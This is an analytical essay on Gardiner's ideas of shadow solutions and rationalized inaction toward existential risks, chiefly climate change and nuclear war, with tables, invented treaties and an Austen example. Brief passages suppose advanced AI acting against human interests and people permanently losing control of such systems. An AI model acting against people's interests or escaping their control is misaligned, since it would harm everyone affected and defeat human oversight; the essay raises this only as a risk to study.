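# Shadow Solutions and Rationalized Inaction in Responses to Existential Risk

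## Why those who decide can leave a danger to others

A shadow solution is a policy or agreement that leaders present as the answer to a grave danger, though it deals only with the narrower concerns of people who have power over policy. The term comes from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's work on climate ethics. In rationalized inaction, which is closely related, people fail to act and defend the failure with reasons that do not really explain it or would not justify it. Both are easier to understand when the people able to reduce a danger are not the ones who stand to lose most from it, as is the case with some of the gravest dangers.

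### Which dangers are existential

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom excluded disasters from which humanity could recover, such as a conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, horrible as these would be. Hilary Greaves adds in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, at the latest when the universe runs down, so the catastrophe is premature extinction.

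Climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence do not all qualify equally as existential risks, and people disagree most about climate change. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk that updates his book on existential risk, judged that the existential part of the climate risk had fallen. Emissions were heading for a path between the lower two of four standard scenarios, far from the worst one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, had also narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Much of the existential risk came from the extreme cases, which now look less likely.

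Gardiner is more pessimistic in *Paris in a Stormy Climate*, a 2026 reply to commentators. He cites a UN projection in which current policies leave a 10 per cent chance of warming above 3.3°C by 2100, with an error bar that reaches 4.6°C, and researchers who link warming of 4–5°C with global catastrophes that could threaten civilization. This evidence gives strong reason for alarm, but it does not show that humanity could never recover, which the definition requires.

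Ord knows of no scientific pathway from an all-out nuclear war with current arsenals to human extinction, though he thinks the arsenals will probably grow. COVID-19 was not an existential risk, and his worry about pandemics is largely about research that makes pathogens deadlier or more contagious. With AI, there is no earlier disaster to use as a baseline. The fear is that systems more capable than people will act against human interests and nobody will be able to stop them. Ord thinks a race between the world's largest companies will tempt developers to cut corners on safety. It is easier to describe how an engineered pathogen or an out-of-control AI could cause extinction than how warming or a war with today's weapons could, but nobody has good frequencies for estimating how probable those paths are.

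### The perfect moral storm

In *A Perfect Moral Storm*, Gardiner (2006) claims that climate change brings together several difficulties, each of which makes it tempting to behave badly and makes the others worse. He took the image of the storm from Sebastian Junger's book about the *Andrea Gail*, a fishing boat caught where several storms met.

The global storm is the familiar problem that emissions from any country warm the whole planet, a vast number of people and firms produce them, and no world government can make anyone stop. The result looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Every country would rather have all countries restrict their pollution than none, but each prefers not to restrict its own, whatever the others do. The poorer nations did least to cause the problem, face the worst of it and have little power to hold the rich ones to account. Gardiner still treats this storm as the comparatively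 hopeful part, because countries deal with one another repeatedly over trade and security and so could, in principle, agree on penalties that deter free riding.

The intergenerational storm comes from the same scattering of causes and effects, but over time. *We Never Had Paris* (Gardiner, 2026) cites IPCC estimates that 15 to 40 per cent of a pulse of carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for more than a thousand years, and that over two thousand years the sea would rise by 2–3 metres with 1.5°C of warming and by 19–22 metres with 5°C. But the cheap energy is available immediately, and elected politicians rarely look beyond the next election or their own careers.

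Gardiner (2014), in *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, adds to these two an ecological storm, in which people are also tempted to push burdens onto animals and the rest of nature. The last storm is theoretical, because moral and political theories deal poorly with scientific uncertainty, fairness between generations and people whose existence depends on the choice under discussion. Where the storms meet, Gardiner expects moral corruption, in which people distort how they think and talk about their duties in ways that suit those who would bear the burden of meeting them.

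Daniel Shahar and David Schmidtz broadly accept Gardiner's diagnosis but object to the metaphor of a perfect storm, because a perfect storm is a freak event, whereas diplomacy fails on hard problems all the time. Gardiner replies that he had already left the word "unusual" out of his definition in the paper they were discussing, and that he sees the core of the problem as a standing threat that societies should expect to meet again. Matthias Fritsch would give capitalism a larger role. Gardiner answers that his own analysis is a necessary and central part of the explanation but not a sufficient one, and that the Soviet command economies also had a poor environmental record.

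### Four groups in a row

Gardiner thinks the intergenerational storm is the worst of them, and he explains why with a simple model, whose assumptions he sets out in *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations* (Gardiner, 2022). In the model, groups of people live one after another, with no overlap. Each group cares only about what happens in its own time, and it can affect later groups but not earlier ones. Each can do something that benefits it modestly but severely harms every later group. No other factor disturbs this pattern.

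Suppose each of four successive groups gains 10 from the activity and imposes a loss of 30 on every later group.

| Group | Own gain | Cost from earlier groups | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| Second | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| Third | 10 | 60 | −50 |
| Fourth | 10 | 90 | −80 |

If all four groups had abstained, each would have ended at zero. The last three would much prefer that outcome, but the first would not, and it moves first. By abstaining, it would give up 10 and spare the later groups a combined loss of 90, but in the model it gives their losses no weight. The fourth group is already down 90 when its turn comes. It would end at −80 by going ahead and −90 by abstaining, so it goes ahead too, and a fifth group would start at −120.

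Intergenerational buck-passing means taking benefits now while leaving serious harms or risks to later people, who cannot object. It is harder to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. In that dilemma, everyone gains if all cooperate, and the parties can threaten, reward and repay one another. In buck-passing, the first group gains nothing from cooperating, and once it defects, its successors lose their reason to cooperate. The groups also never meet, so later ones cannot reward or punish earlier ones. Gardiner thinks any reasonable ethical theory would condemn this behaviour, and he would reject a theory that did not. His judgment is hard to dispute within the model, which assumes a small gain for some and a severe loss for everyone after them.

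Real generations overlap, many people care what happens to their grandchildren, and the energy use that warms the planet has also helped produce roads, medicine and knowledge that later people inherit. Gardiner grants that overlap complicates the problem but denies that it removes it, and some evidence supports him. He cites a 2021 study by Thiery and colleagues on lifetime exposure to extreme events such as heatwaves. The course of future warming made relatively little difference to the exposure of people over 55 in 2020, while children under 10 faced about a fourfold increase even if warming stopped at 1.5°C. The people with the most say can therefore have quite different interests from those with the most at stake, even when both are alive at the same time.

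The model assumes that those who decide are indifferent to later people, and shows that this indifference can lead to ruin even when they bear no malice and have the facts right. It cannot establish whether a particular government acted from indifference, which requires historical evidence.

### Dangers that arrive all at once

Nuclear war would not develop gradually like sea-level rise, but Matthew Rendall (2022) argues in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* that a model built for climate change still applies to it, because small yearly risks add up. If the chance of disaster is *p* in every year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance is about 4 per cent over a four-year term of office, 26 per cent over 30 years and 63 per cent over a century.

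A government that leaves the risk as it is will therefore probably escape the consequences. Any serious attempt to lower the risk burdens the government at once and earns it little credit if it works, because nobody can show that a war was prevented. The advantages of nuclear weapons, which Rendall lists as status and a widely believed reduction in conventional war, are immediate. In an earlier paper, *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*, Rendall (2007) wrote more bluntly that deterrence gives the living "a better chance of dying in bed" and leaves later generations to deal with the consequences.

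The total of 63 per cent for a century depends on an uncertain estimate of the yearly risk. Rendall says only that the annual risk of nuclear war is probably closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. On a scale of ratios, the midpoint between those is one in ten thousand, which would make the total for a century about 1 per cent. He also holds that war is nearly certain in the long run if nothing changes, but this follows only if the yearly risk does not shrink towards zero. If it started at 1 per cent and halved every decade, the chance of war over all future time would be about 18 per cent. So the case for acting early survives, but the 63 per cent figure is an illustration rather than a forecast.

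The likeness to the four groups is also loose. In Gardiner's model each group makes things worse for the next, whereas under a constant risk, a generation that gets through its 30 years hands on the same 26 per cent that it received. The first generation is the most likely to suffer the disaster, at 26 per cent against 19 for the second and 14 for the third, because later generations face it only if the earlier ones were spared. The first generation can still pass the buck, because the remaining 74 per cent lies beyond its lifetime and because the damage would last. Rendall (2021) points out in *Nuclear Deterrence* that most of the harm from a major nuclear war would fall on third parties: people in neutral countries, animals and, above all, future generations. Extinction fits the model even less well, since it would leave no successors to bear the harm. The loss would be that they never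 lived, and how to count such a loss is one of the questions on which Gardiner finds existing theories weak.

The largest difference is that a sudden disaster may strike the people who decide. No current official will live to see the sea rise by 19 metres, but any of them could die in a nuclear war next year. That risk gives them a selfish reason to act, which the first group in the model lacks.

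The survey evidence that Rendall collects suggests that self-interest has been a surprisingly weak motive for acting against the danger of nuclear war. Americans' answers in the 1980s implied that they saw about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. At the University of New Hampshire, 44 per cent of the students surveyed put the chance of nuclear war before 2000 at half or more, yet only 12 per cent were involved in any activity directly related to the arms race. When Americans were asked why they had not named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, they most often replied that it was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were already here.

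These findings suggest that fear for oneself does not guarantee action, even against sudden dangers. But people who expect to die in a war are hardly passing its harm on to their descendants, so buck-passing cannot be the whole explanation for their inaction. Rendall's other material points to procrastination and a sense that nothing can be done. People also sincerely disagree about the remedy. For example, Americans who see a greater threat of nuclear attack are more strongly in favour of keeping nuclear weapons.

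A selfish reason can also produce the wrong kind of action. In a chapter on abrupt climate change, Gardiner considers whether a generation would overcome its inertia if it expected disaster in its own lifetime. He finds that its stronger motive to adapt may conflict with the interests of later people. For example, a country can build sea walls to protect itself without cutting its emissions. *False Twins*, a comparison of nuclear deterrence with climate inaction, treats the nuclear form of the injustice as especially hard to recognize and address because its timing is unpredictable, the incentives behind it are resilient, and public attention to it has stagnated.

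Gardiner applies the analysis to more than climate. He lists nuclear proliferation among the real cases, and in his 2026 reply to commentators he adds artificial intelligence, while noting that most real cases are "degenerate", meaning that they show the pattern only in part. He does not work out the AI case, in which much depends on timing. If serious harm came within a few years, the victims would include the developers and officials who took the risk, along with people in other countries who had no say, and the problem would look more like the global storm than the intergenerational one. If the harm were slow to appear, or if people permanently lost control of such systems, later generations would be in a position much closer to that of the fourth group.

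## What makes a response a shadow solution

A generation that leaves a danger to its successors has a reason to hide what it is doing, and it can do so by adopting a policy that appears to address the danger. Gardiner set out the idea of a shadow solution in his 2011 book *A Perfect Moral Storm*, which shares its title with the earlier paper, and restated it in *We Never Had Paris*. His example there is a climate deal that protects vested interests and the leaders' own constituencies, but which the leaders present to the public as a great victory for humanity and future generations.

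Under this definition, a policy is a shadow solution if leaders claim that it addresses the danger, it is designed to address only a narrower problem that matters to people with power, and leaders present it in a way that hides the difference.

The wording of the second condition has changed. Gardiner (2013) described agreements that "pay lip service to wider ideals" and deliver very little of substance. A large and expensive policy could hardly fit that description. Under the 2026 version, such a policy can be a shadow solution, because a proposal may involve significant action and still miss the moral problem. For example, a country might spend a twentieth of its income on sea walls that last 40 years. The later wording is better because the size of a budget does not show whom the money protects.

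The third condition excludes open selfishness. A government that promises to protect its living citizens for 40 years and admits that it will do nothing for anyone later may be acting badly, but it is not offering a shadow solution. This condition is hard to apply when many people present the same policy. In 2001, governments rescued the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, after the United States had pulled out. Gardiner quotes the EU's environment commissioner, who said that the delegates could now "look our children in the eye". He also quotes Belgium's energy minister, who could point to at least ten shortcomings but preferred an imperfect agreement to a perfect one that did not exist. The minister disclosed much more about the treaty's flaws than the commissioner did. The condition probably depends on the public's overall impression.

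### Three versions of the same negotiation

Countries that negotiate over a shared danger may be trying to solve different problems, depending on whom their leaders serve. Gardiner describes three possibilities. In the first, leaders are stewards who try to protect all their country's current and future citizens, indefinitely. In the second, they serve only current citizens, perhaps mainly the older and more powerful ones, and consider only what happens in those people's lifetimes. In the third, political and economic leaders serve only themselves and look no further than the next few elections or business cycles.

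Suppose that governments can agree on light, moderate or deep cuts in emissions. The numbers here are invented, and the damage avoided is cumulative.

| Cuts | Cost now | Damage avoided within 10 years | Within 40 years | Over all time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Moderate | 5 | 3 | 12 | 60 |
| Deep | 20 | 4 | 18 | 300 |

Leaders who look ten years ahead choose light cuts, which bring a net gain of 1. Moderate cuts would lose 2 and deep cuts 16. Over 40 years, moderate cuts are best, with a gain of 7, and deep cuts lose 2. Stewards choose deep cuts, for a gain of 280.

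A treaty on light cuts could still be a real diplomatic achievement. If no country would have made even those cuts alone, the negotiators had to overcome free riding to get them, and every government might then comply. But the treaty would completely solve the elite's problem while preventing only 10 of the 300 units of avoidable damage.

The table covers only the time horizon. An elite also considers fewer people, and a short horizon changes the kind of action as well as the amount. Gardiner expects a policy biased towards older people to favour 40-year adaptation plans, military spending and solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) over emissions cuts. Such a policy could even be generous to poor countries. He worries about "unholy alliances against the future", in which rich countries offer poorer ones a larger share of the short-term gains from fossil fuels in return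 for helping to pass the costs on to future generations.

The three versions also lead to different explanations of weak action. The philosophers Rory Smead and Ronald Sandler compared climate politics to a stag hunt, a game in which each hunter can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag, which everyone would prefer, takes the whole group. If nobody trusts the others to turn up, they all settle for hare. In this comparison, weak action is the hare, and better coordination would help countries get the stag. Gardiner replied that for governments biased towards the living, weak action may already be the stag. If so, they have coordinated on what they wanted, and more trust between them would change little.

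Gardiner also complains, fairly, that most policy analysts assume the stewardship version without argument and so never consider buck-passing between generations. He suggests that real stewards would be far less tempted to free-ride, and perhaps not tempted at all, but this is true only of some countries. In the table, deep cuts avoid 15 units of damage for each unit of cost. If the damage avoided is proportional to the cuts, a steward whose country would suffer more than a fifteenth of the total damage gains by cutting alone. A steward whose country would suffer a smaller share still does better by leaving the cuts to others, even if he cares about all future generations of his own citizens, as long as he doesn't care about anyone else's. So a weak treaty does not prove that the leaders who signed it were thinking only of the short term.

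### Neighbouring ideas

Greenwashing is the most familiar concept related to the shadow solution. Gardiner quotes a dictionary that defines greenwashing, roughly, as using misleading publicity to hide environmental harm and look good. An oil company can do that with just an advertisement, whereas a shadow solution is a policy that benefits somebody, though its promoters may use greenwashing to sell it.

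Organized hypocrisy is a gap between words and deeds. The organization theorist Nils Brunsson applied the idea to organizations that meet some conflicting demands with talk and others with action. The political scientist Stephen Krasner used the phrase for rules of sovereignty that states profess but often break. Gardiner quotes Robert Keohane and David Victor, who see organized hypocrisy in climate politics because governments make general promises but are unwilling to pay much to keep them.

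A response is a shadow solution, rather than hypocrisy, if the danger would remain even if everyone kept their word. Governments that promise the deep cuts in the table and make none are hypocritical, because keeping the promise would deal with the danger. A promise of light cuts is a shadow solution, because governments could keep it in full and the danger would remain. Real agreements can combine the two when governments ignore an ambitious goal but meet the modest duties that come with it.

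In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described a similar pattern in organizations, which they called decoupling. Organizations adopt formal rules and offices because outsiders expect them, then keep them separate from the daily work. A good safety law that inspectors ignore is an example. A law that inspectors enforce strictly but that covers only the minor hazards is closer to a shadow solution. Decoupling can be harmless, since people sometimes do good work by ignoring silly rules.

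Symbolic policy is the concept closest to a shadow solution. Murray Edelman, a political scientist, argued in the 1960s that laws to regulate business often reassured the general public, which then stopped pressing, while organized groups got the material benefits. Gardiner's account differs mainly in who loses. In Edelman's, the losers are a living public that may eventually notice. Gardiner points out in the University of Washington's *Climate change stirs perfect moral storm prof says* (2011) that future generations and nonhuman nature, unlike victims in an ordinary political conflict, cannot speak out and put pressure on those who harm them. A shadow solution at their expense may therefore last much longer.

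Honest failures and reasonable compromises can look like shadow solutions from outside. In an honest failure, people use the evidence they have to try to reduce the danger, but don't succeed. In a reasonable compromise, they accept less than they wanted, for reasons they can state openly, and don't pretend that the rest of the problem is solved. Someone must also speak for the people who will bear the burden of the compromise. An agreement between two governments that leaves that burden to people alive in 2150 doesn't meet this condition if nobody represented them.

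### Whether anyone has to be lying

Some of Gardiner's language suggests deliberate deceit. He describes leaders who claim to be working on the stewardship problem when their real aim is narrower, and a shadow solution "masquerading as the real thing". But he plays down intention when critics press him on it.

One of those critics, the philosopher Christopher Preston, thought that talk of moral corruption would make well-meaning geoengineering researchers defensive, and that people should take the researchers at their word. Gardiner answered that he was mainly concerned with public discussion and how to protect it, rather than with blame. In a setting prone to corruption, he added, "perhaps their intentions make little difference." He returns to the point in *Paris in a Stormy Climate*, reporting that many people see international institutions as largely a front for partial interests, "in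 effect even if not in intent". He also cites Elisa Morgera, the UN special rapporteur on climate change. She suspects that the builders of the climate regime locked in an ineffective approach, perhaps unconsciously, and that negotiators who believe in gradual change are now acting in good faith when they resist replacing it.

A policy is a shadow solution only if it has a narrow design because that design suits people with power over it. This can happen without anyone lying. A bad effect alone is not enough, because almost every failed policy leaves some powerful person better off, and the term would cover far too much.

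Such a link can exist without anyone planning it. Suppose officials draft 20 proposals in good faith, and ministers drop every one that would cost their supporters money. The three that survive will suit those supporters, although no drafter intended this and each minister may have made only one or two decisions that seemed sensible. Bargaining can have similar results. Gardiner repeats Dan Sarewitz's account of serving on an expert panel that reported on geoengineering. Sarewitz and other members gave way on some points to gain influence over others that mattered more to them. A report produced this way may not express anybody's considered view.

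The third condition can hold without lies too, since leaders may sincerely believe their own praise of a treaty. Their intentions then affect how much blame they deserve, but not whether the public has been misled about the danger. This reading does require more evidence, because a critic has to show both that a policy falls short and that it does so because of whose interests shaped it.

### Three invented treaties

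Suppose governments fear an engineered pandemic and sign a treaty to screen every order for synthetic DNA. They fund the screening properly, and their scientists expect it to stop nearly all attempts. If it turns out to be useless because of a gap nobody knew about, the treaty is an honest failure. Suppose instead that experts knew about the gap, but closing it would have hurt the companies that advised the ministers, so the subject never reached the agenda. Every official who signed may have been just as sincere, but the treaty is now a shadow solution because the companies' interests explain the gap.

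In the second case, leaders sign an empty climate treaty to get past an election. Two years later an unrelated invention makes clean energy so cheap that nobody wants coal, and the danger passes. The treaty was still a shadow solution, because its design and presentation have not changed. Gardiner accepts that luck solves some problems but says relying on it is often morally impermissible.

The case is harder if the treaty itself included a small research grant, added to please one minister's region, and that grant paid for the invention. In that case, the treaty saved a great many people. The label "shadow solution" concerns whether leaders acted defensibly when they signed, which is a separate question from whether the world went better than it would have without the treaty. A treaty can therefore be a shadow solution and still do good, and its good results don't show that its makers took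 the danger seriously.

In the third case, two nuclear powers have 5,000 warheads each. Their negotiators want to go down to 1,000, but neither legislature will ratify anything below 4,500, so they settle on that. If both governments say that the cut is small and the danger remains, they have made a compromise. If they announce that they have ended the nuclear threat, the treaty has the claim and the misleading presentation that a shadow solution requires, and whether it is one depends on why the legislatures refused deeper cuts. Members who sincerely believed that deeper cuts would make war more likely were trying to reduce the danger, even if they were mistaken. If they were protecting jobs at weapons plants in their districts, a narrower concern determined the limit, and the treaty is a shadow solution even though the negotiators could not have got a larger cut.

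Gardiner objects to defending an agreement as the best anyone could do. He thinks we should acknowledge the limits of current institutions without accepting them. His dispute with the legal scholar David Weisbach, his co-author on a 2016 debate book, shows why. Weisbach holds that no leader can explain to citizens why a new, working power plant has to close, so climate policy must let existing plants operate until the end of their working lives. He also says that existing infrastructure will use up most of the emissions allowed for even a 50–50 chance of staying below 2°C. Gardiner replies that a constraint that makes the goal unreachable is a key part of the problem, and that policy should try to loosen it.

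That is right about those who impose the constraint but too hard on people who merely work under it. The negotiator who brought home 4,500 warheads had no power over the legislature and can plead that nothing better was possible, but the legislature can't, because it was what ruled out a better result.

### What could count against the label

In his 2011 book, Gardiner predicted that shadow solutions would improve. He thought that as the threat grew and the people in charge aged, a strategy that served only the living would increasingly favor cutting emissions. He illustrated this with a simple model in which two generations of the rich and powerful share control at any time.

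| Period | One generation in power | The other | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2009 | Resists action | Wants only cuts that also pay for themselves | Very weak action |
| 2010–2029 | Resists cuts | Wants modestly more than that | Better, but still modest |
| 2030–2049 | Resists cuts | Wants substantial cuts, though less than before it held power | Better cuts, with the main effort going into adaptation, military spending and geoengineering research |

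This account fits both inaction and modest action now followed by stronger action later. Defenders of climate agreements could fairly ask what governments could do that would not fit it. If every response would fit, calling one a "shadow solution" disparages it without showing anything about it.

Gardiner says his analysis was "a bold hypothesis that could have been falsified by events". When he first criticized the climate process, many people rejected his view and others were confident that the process would work. He thinks a quarter of a century of disappointing results strongly supports him. The results do give him some support, because rapid and deep cuts would have been evidence against his hypothesis. But other theories also predicted disappointment. Ordinary free riding between countries leads to weak treaties even among perfect stewards of small countries, and Shahar and Schmidtz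 expect diplomacy to fail on any problem this hard. The disappointing results are therefore evidence against the optimists, but they don't show which pessimistic theory was right.

He also objects to how defenders measure success. They count any improvement as a partial success for the process, he says, when they should judge it against the goal that governments set themselves. He compares them to a coach who promises to win everything, misses the playoffs, and then claims credit for beating a couple of weak teams. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that the coach succeeded, but it doesn't explain why the team lost. The coach may have cared only about keeping the job or may have worked hard against stronger opponents, and only the first case resembles a shadow solution.

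Gardiner's most useful reply is that some progress is not enough to defeat his analysis. He says an agreement must achieve so much, and "of the right kind", that nobody could reasonably still call it a shadow solution. He does not say how much would be enough. He comes closest to defining the right kind in a list of features he asked for in 2004, long before the Paris Agreement, which he now says has failed. The list includes a global cap on emissions that tightens over time, restrictions on almost every country, strict compliance rules with links to trade and security, and a fair division of the costs. Because he published the list in advance, governments could have proved him wrong by meeting it.

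The invented treaties in the first table suggest a sharper standard. Moderate cuts cost the living 5 and save them 12 within 40 years, so a generation that cared only about itself would make them. Deep cuts cost 20 and save it only 18, so governments that knowingly made them would be giving something up for people they will never meet. No account based on the interests of the living could explain that choice. The theory is therefore refutable in principle, provided that critics estimate what the living stand to gain before they see what governments do. If they raise the estimate each time governments do more, the charge that nothing could refute the theory is justified.

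Both a selfish generation and a group of well-meaning stewards hampered by free riding would make moderate progress, so moderate progress alone is not evidence for either. Gardiner would need cases in which the two explanations predict different outcomes. The most promising are problems inside a single country whose harms arrive late, such as the storage of long-lived nuclear waste, which he lists among his examples. No foreign government can free-ride on a well-built waste store. If a country still neglects its waste, a short time horizon becomes a much better explanation, though doubt about what people will need in 500 years could also play a part.

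Gardiner reasonably insists that defenders of the Paris Agreement must show that it caused the improvements they credit to it. His side must meet the same standard. A treaty's weakness may suit the people in power without that being why the treaty is weak. Evidence about the cause has to come from the negotiations, such as who removed a strong clause and what they stood to lose if it stayed.

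## Moral corruption and the reasons given for not acting

A shadow solution works only if enough people accept it, and those who would have to make sacrifices for a real solution have an obvious reason to accept a shadow one. Gardiner treats shadow solutions as one product of moral corruption, the self-serving distortion of how people think and talk about their duties. Moral corruption can also occur without any policy, when people find reasons to do nothing.

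*Climate Change and Moral Corruption* (Di Paola, 2013) quotes a fuller definition from Gardiner's 2011 book, which took it from Immanuel Kant. Moral corruption begins with a tendency to rationalize, or to look for respectable reasons for what one already wants to do. People who rationalize question whether a moral claim is valid or how strict it is. They bend the claim to suit their wishes, which removes whatever made them respect it.

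Moral corruption in Gardiner's sense involves confusion about what one ought to do, which everyday corruption, weakness of will and selfishness need not. A building inspector who takes £500 to pass a dangerous wall knows what the rules require. A weak-willed smoker agrees that he should stop but lights up anyway, and a selfish person says that his own interests come first. The smoker becomes corrupt in Gardiner's sense when he decides that doctors exaggerate, and the inspector when he decides that the building code is fussy and his children need the money more.

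### Eight forms

In 2006 Gardiner listed eight ways moral corruption can happen, and he still uses the list. He thought the names were nearly self-explanatory and discussed only selective attention at any length. The definitions below therefore follow ordinary usage, and the examples are invented.

| Form | What it is | Example | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Drawing attention to something that matters less | A fuel company urges customers to measure their own emissions | Speech |
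| Complacency | Being too easily satisfied with what people have done | "At least we're doing something" | Belief |
| Unreasonable doubt | Asking for proof that no evidence could supply | A minister answers every study by asking for one more | Belief or speech |
| Selective attention | Dwelling on whatever excuses inaction | An official remembers the error bars in a forecast and forgets the forecast | Belief or speech |
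| Delusion | Holding firmly to a belief that the evidence plainly contradicts | A negotiator sincerely thinks a tiny cut has ended the danger | Belief |
| Pandering | Offering people what they want instead of what the danger requires | A party promises voters safety at no cost | Speech and policy |
| False witness | Vouching for something one knows is untrue | A negotiator praises a treaty that he privately thinks is empty | Speech |
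| Hypocrisy | Professing a standard without living by it | A government tells others to close coal mines and opens its own | Speech and conduct |

On these definitions, only false witness requires dishonesty. Pandering and hypocrisy often involve it, but a politician may share the voters' hope for a free solution, and a hypocrite may not have noticed the gap between his words and his conduct. The other five can be sincere, although a cynic can encourage them on purpose. For example, a company that accepts the science can still pay to spread doubt about it.

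Listeners often cannot tell one form of moral corruption from another. Gardiner sees a risk of both delusion and false witness when leaders lavish praise on weak agreements, and the speech would sound the same in either case. He classes shadow solutions as pandering. As an example of complacency, he complains in Conrad, Garland and Shoval's *Interview with Professor Stephen M. Gardiner on climate change and philosophy* (2021) that people act as though doing something proves they can't be corrupt. He said global emissions needed to fall by 6 or 7 per cent every year for the rest of the decade, and nobody thought that year's climate talks in Glasgow had come close to that.

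Selective attention is easy on a complicated subject because each consideration may be real. Gardiner describes politicians who stress scientific uncertainty, or economic calculations that give future harm very little weight, and who say much less about the scientific consensus. He suspects that scholars may do something similar when they treat climate change only as a problem of cooperation between countries, which is convenient for people alive today. But scholars had studied cooperation between contemporaries for decades before they turned to the climate, so they may simply have used a familiar approach.

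### A promise argued down to nothing

Gardiner's main illustration of rationalization comes from Jane Austen's novel *Sense and Sensibility* (1811). The dying Henry Dashwood asks John, his son from his first marriage, to look after his stepmother and three half-sisters. John promises to do so and privately decides to give the sisters £1,000 each. He can easily afford it, because he has just come into an estate that adds £4,000 a year to his income, and the gifts would cost him about nine months of that added income.

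John's wife, Fanny, objects that he would be robbing their little boy, and that half-sisters are hardly relations at all. When John mentions his father's last request, she replies that the old man was probably light-headed. She adds that money once parted with never comes back. John cuts the gift to £500 each.

Fanny then observes that the sisters will be comfortable without it. John suggests paying their mother £100 a year instead. Fanny objects that people with annuities live for ever, and that the mother is healthy and barely forty. If she lived another fifteen years, she would cost them the full £1,500. John reduces the offer to a present of £50 now and then. Fanny is now convinced that his father never meant money, only help with finding a small house and moving the furniture, and perhaps some fish and game in season. John agrees that his father must have meant exactly this, and concludes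 that doing more would be unnecessary and possibly improper.

Almost every step appeals to something that can matter morally, such as a father's duty to his son, but the arguments are inconsistent. Fanny opposes a single payment because the money would be gone for good, and she opposes an annuity because the payments would continue. The sisters are at first too distantly related to deserve help and then too well off to need it. Each of John's concessions becomes the starting point for the next, so he never has to choose between giving £3,000 and giving some fish. As Di Paola quotes him, Gardiner says that bad moral arguments let people neglect a duty "while still apparently seizing the moral high ground", and may even lead them to condemn the correct demand as immoral, which John comes very close to doing.

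Gardiner is more concerned with John than with Fanny. John has to make the decision, and in public life he corresponds more to the governments and voters who hear arguments for delay than to the people who make them.

John's conduct is a case of rationalized inaction. His reasons neither explain his failure to act nor justify it, but some reasons have only one of these faults. Suppose a minister opposes a fuel tax because it would hurt poor families. That reason could justify his position. But if officials then design a rebate that leaves those families better off, and he opposes the tax as firmly as before, concern for the families probably didn't explain his position. A minister who dropped her objection after seeing the rebate would not have been rationalizing.

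### Twelve arguments for delay

*Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) catalogues the arguments that people who accept climate change as real use to justify doing little about it. The co-authors drew up a first list from their own knowledge, then refined it using written testimony to the Massachusetts legislature from 2013 to 2018 and media from Germany, Britain, Norway and the United States. They ended with twelve "discourses" in four groups. People who use the arguments in each group answer no to one basic question.

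| Question | Discourses | Nearest of Gardiner's forms |
|---|---|---|
| Is it our responsibility? | Individualism (consumers should change their habits); whataboutism (others emit more); the "free rider" excuse (others will take advantage of us) | Distraction, selective attention |
| Are transformative changes necessary? | Technological optimism; fossil fuel solutionism (the industry is part of the answer); all talk, little action; no sticks, just carrots (voluntary measures only) | Complacency, pandering, hypocrisy |
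| Is action desirable, given the costs? | Appeal to social justice; appeal to well-being; policy perfectionism (going slowly so as not to lose public support) | Selective attention |
| Is it still possible? | Change is impossible; doomism (it is already too late) | Unreasonable doubt, loosely |

Whataboutism is probably the easiest of these arguments to recognize. Lamb and colleagues quote the British politician Nigel Farage, who did not see why a country that produced 1.8 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide should close its aluminium smelters. But fifty countries that each produced 1.8 per cent would together produce 90 per cent, and each could make the same argument. Industries use it too. A board member of a car manufacturer wanted agriculture brought into carbon pricing first, while the Irish Farmers Association recommended that people drive cleaner cars.

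The two lists match only roughly because Lamb and colleagues sort arguments by what they are meant to prove, while Gardiner sorts faults in thinking and speaking. A single argument can therefore involve several of the faults Gardiner lists. For example, a person who tells voters that new technology will soon solve the problem may be complacent, deluded or lying.

The lists also differ in what they include. Lamb and colleagues treat outright denial of climate science as a separate strategy, whereas unreasonable doubt about the science is Gardiner's most obvious example of corruption. Surrender does not fit easily into Gardiner's list. Most of his eight forms make the danger look smaller or the response look better, but a doomist accepts the danger at its worst and still concludes that there is nothing to do. This gap matters beyond climate change, since Rendall found a similar hopelessness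 among people who feared nuclear war.

They also differ over motive. Gardiner's explanation of corruption depends on what people would like to be true, while Lamb and colleagues decline to attribute motives and say that people may use these arguments in good faith. According to Carbon Brief's *How discourses of delay are used to slow climate action*, the arguments are all partly true and probably wouldn't work otherwise. Using one therefore doesn't prove moral corruption. *Intent in climate delay discourses* (Lamb and Mattila, 2025) looks for ways to distinguish interest groups that want delay from citizens with legitimate concerns. The original classification also doesn't measure how common the arguments are or how much delay they cause.

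People who want strong action can also cause delay. Stern (2020), in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, gives the example of campaigners who insist on transformational change and will not consider smaller steps. An obvious person to criticize on these grounds is Gardiner, who wants to replace the Paris Agreement or radically repurpose it. He can fairly answer that he would let the UN process continue while governments built new institutions.

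### From temptation to corruption

Gardiner's reasons for expecting moral corruption amount to an argument in five steps:

1. The people now in charge can gain by leaving serious costs to others, especially later generations.
2. They do not like to think of themselves as people who would do that, or to have others think it.
3. Arguments that seem to permit it therefore attract them, and they check those arguments less carefully than they should.
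4. The problem is complicated enough that such arguments are always available.
5. Distorted ways of thinking and talking spread, and people pass on the costs without admitting it to others or to themselves.

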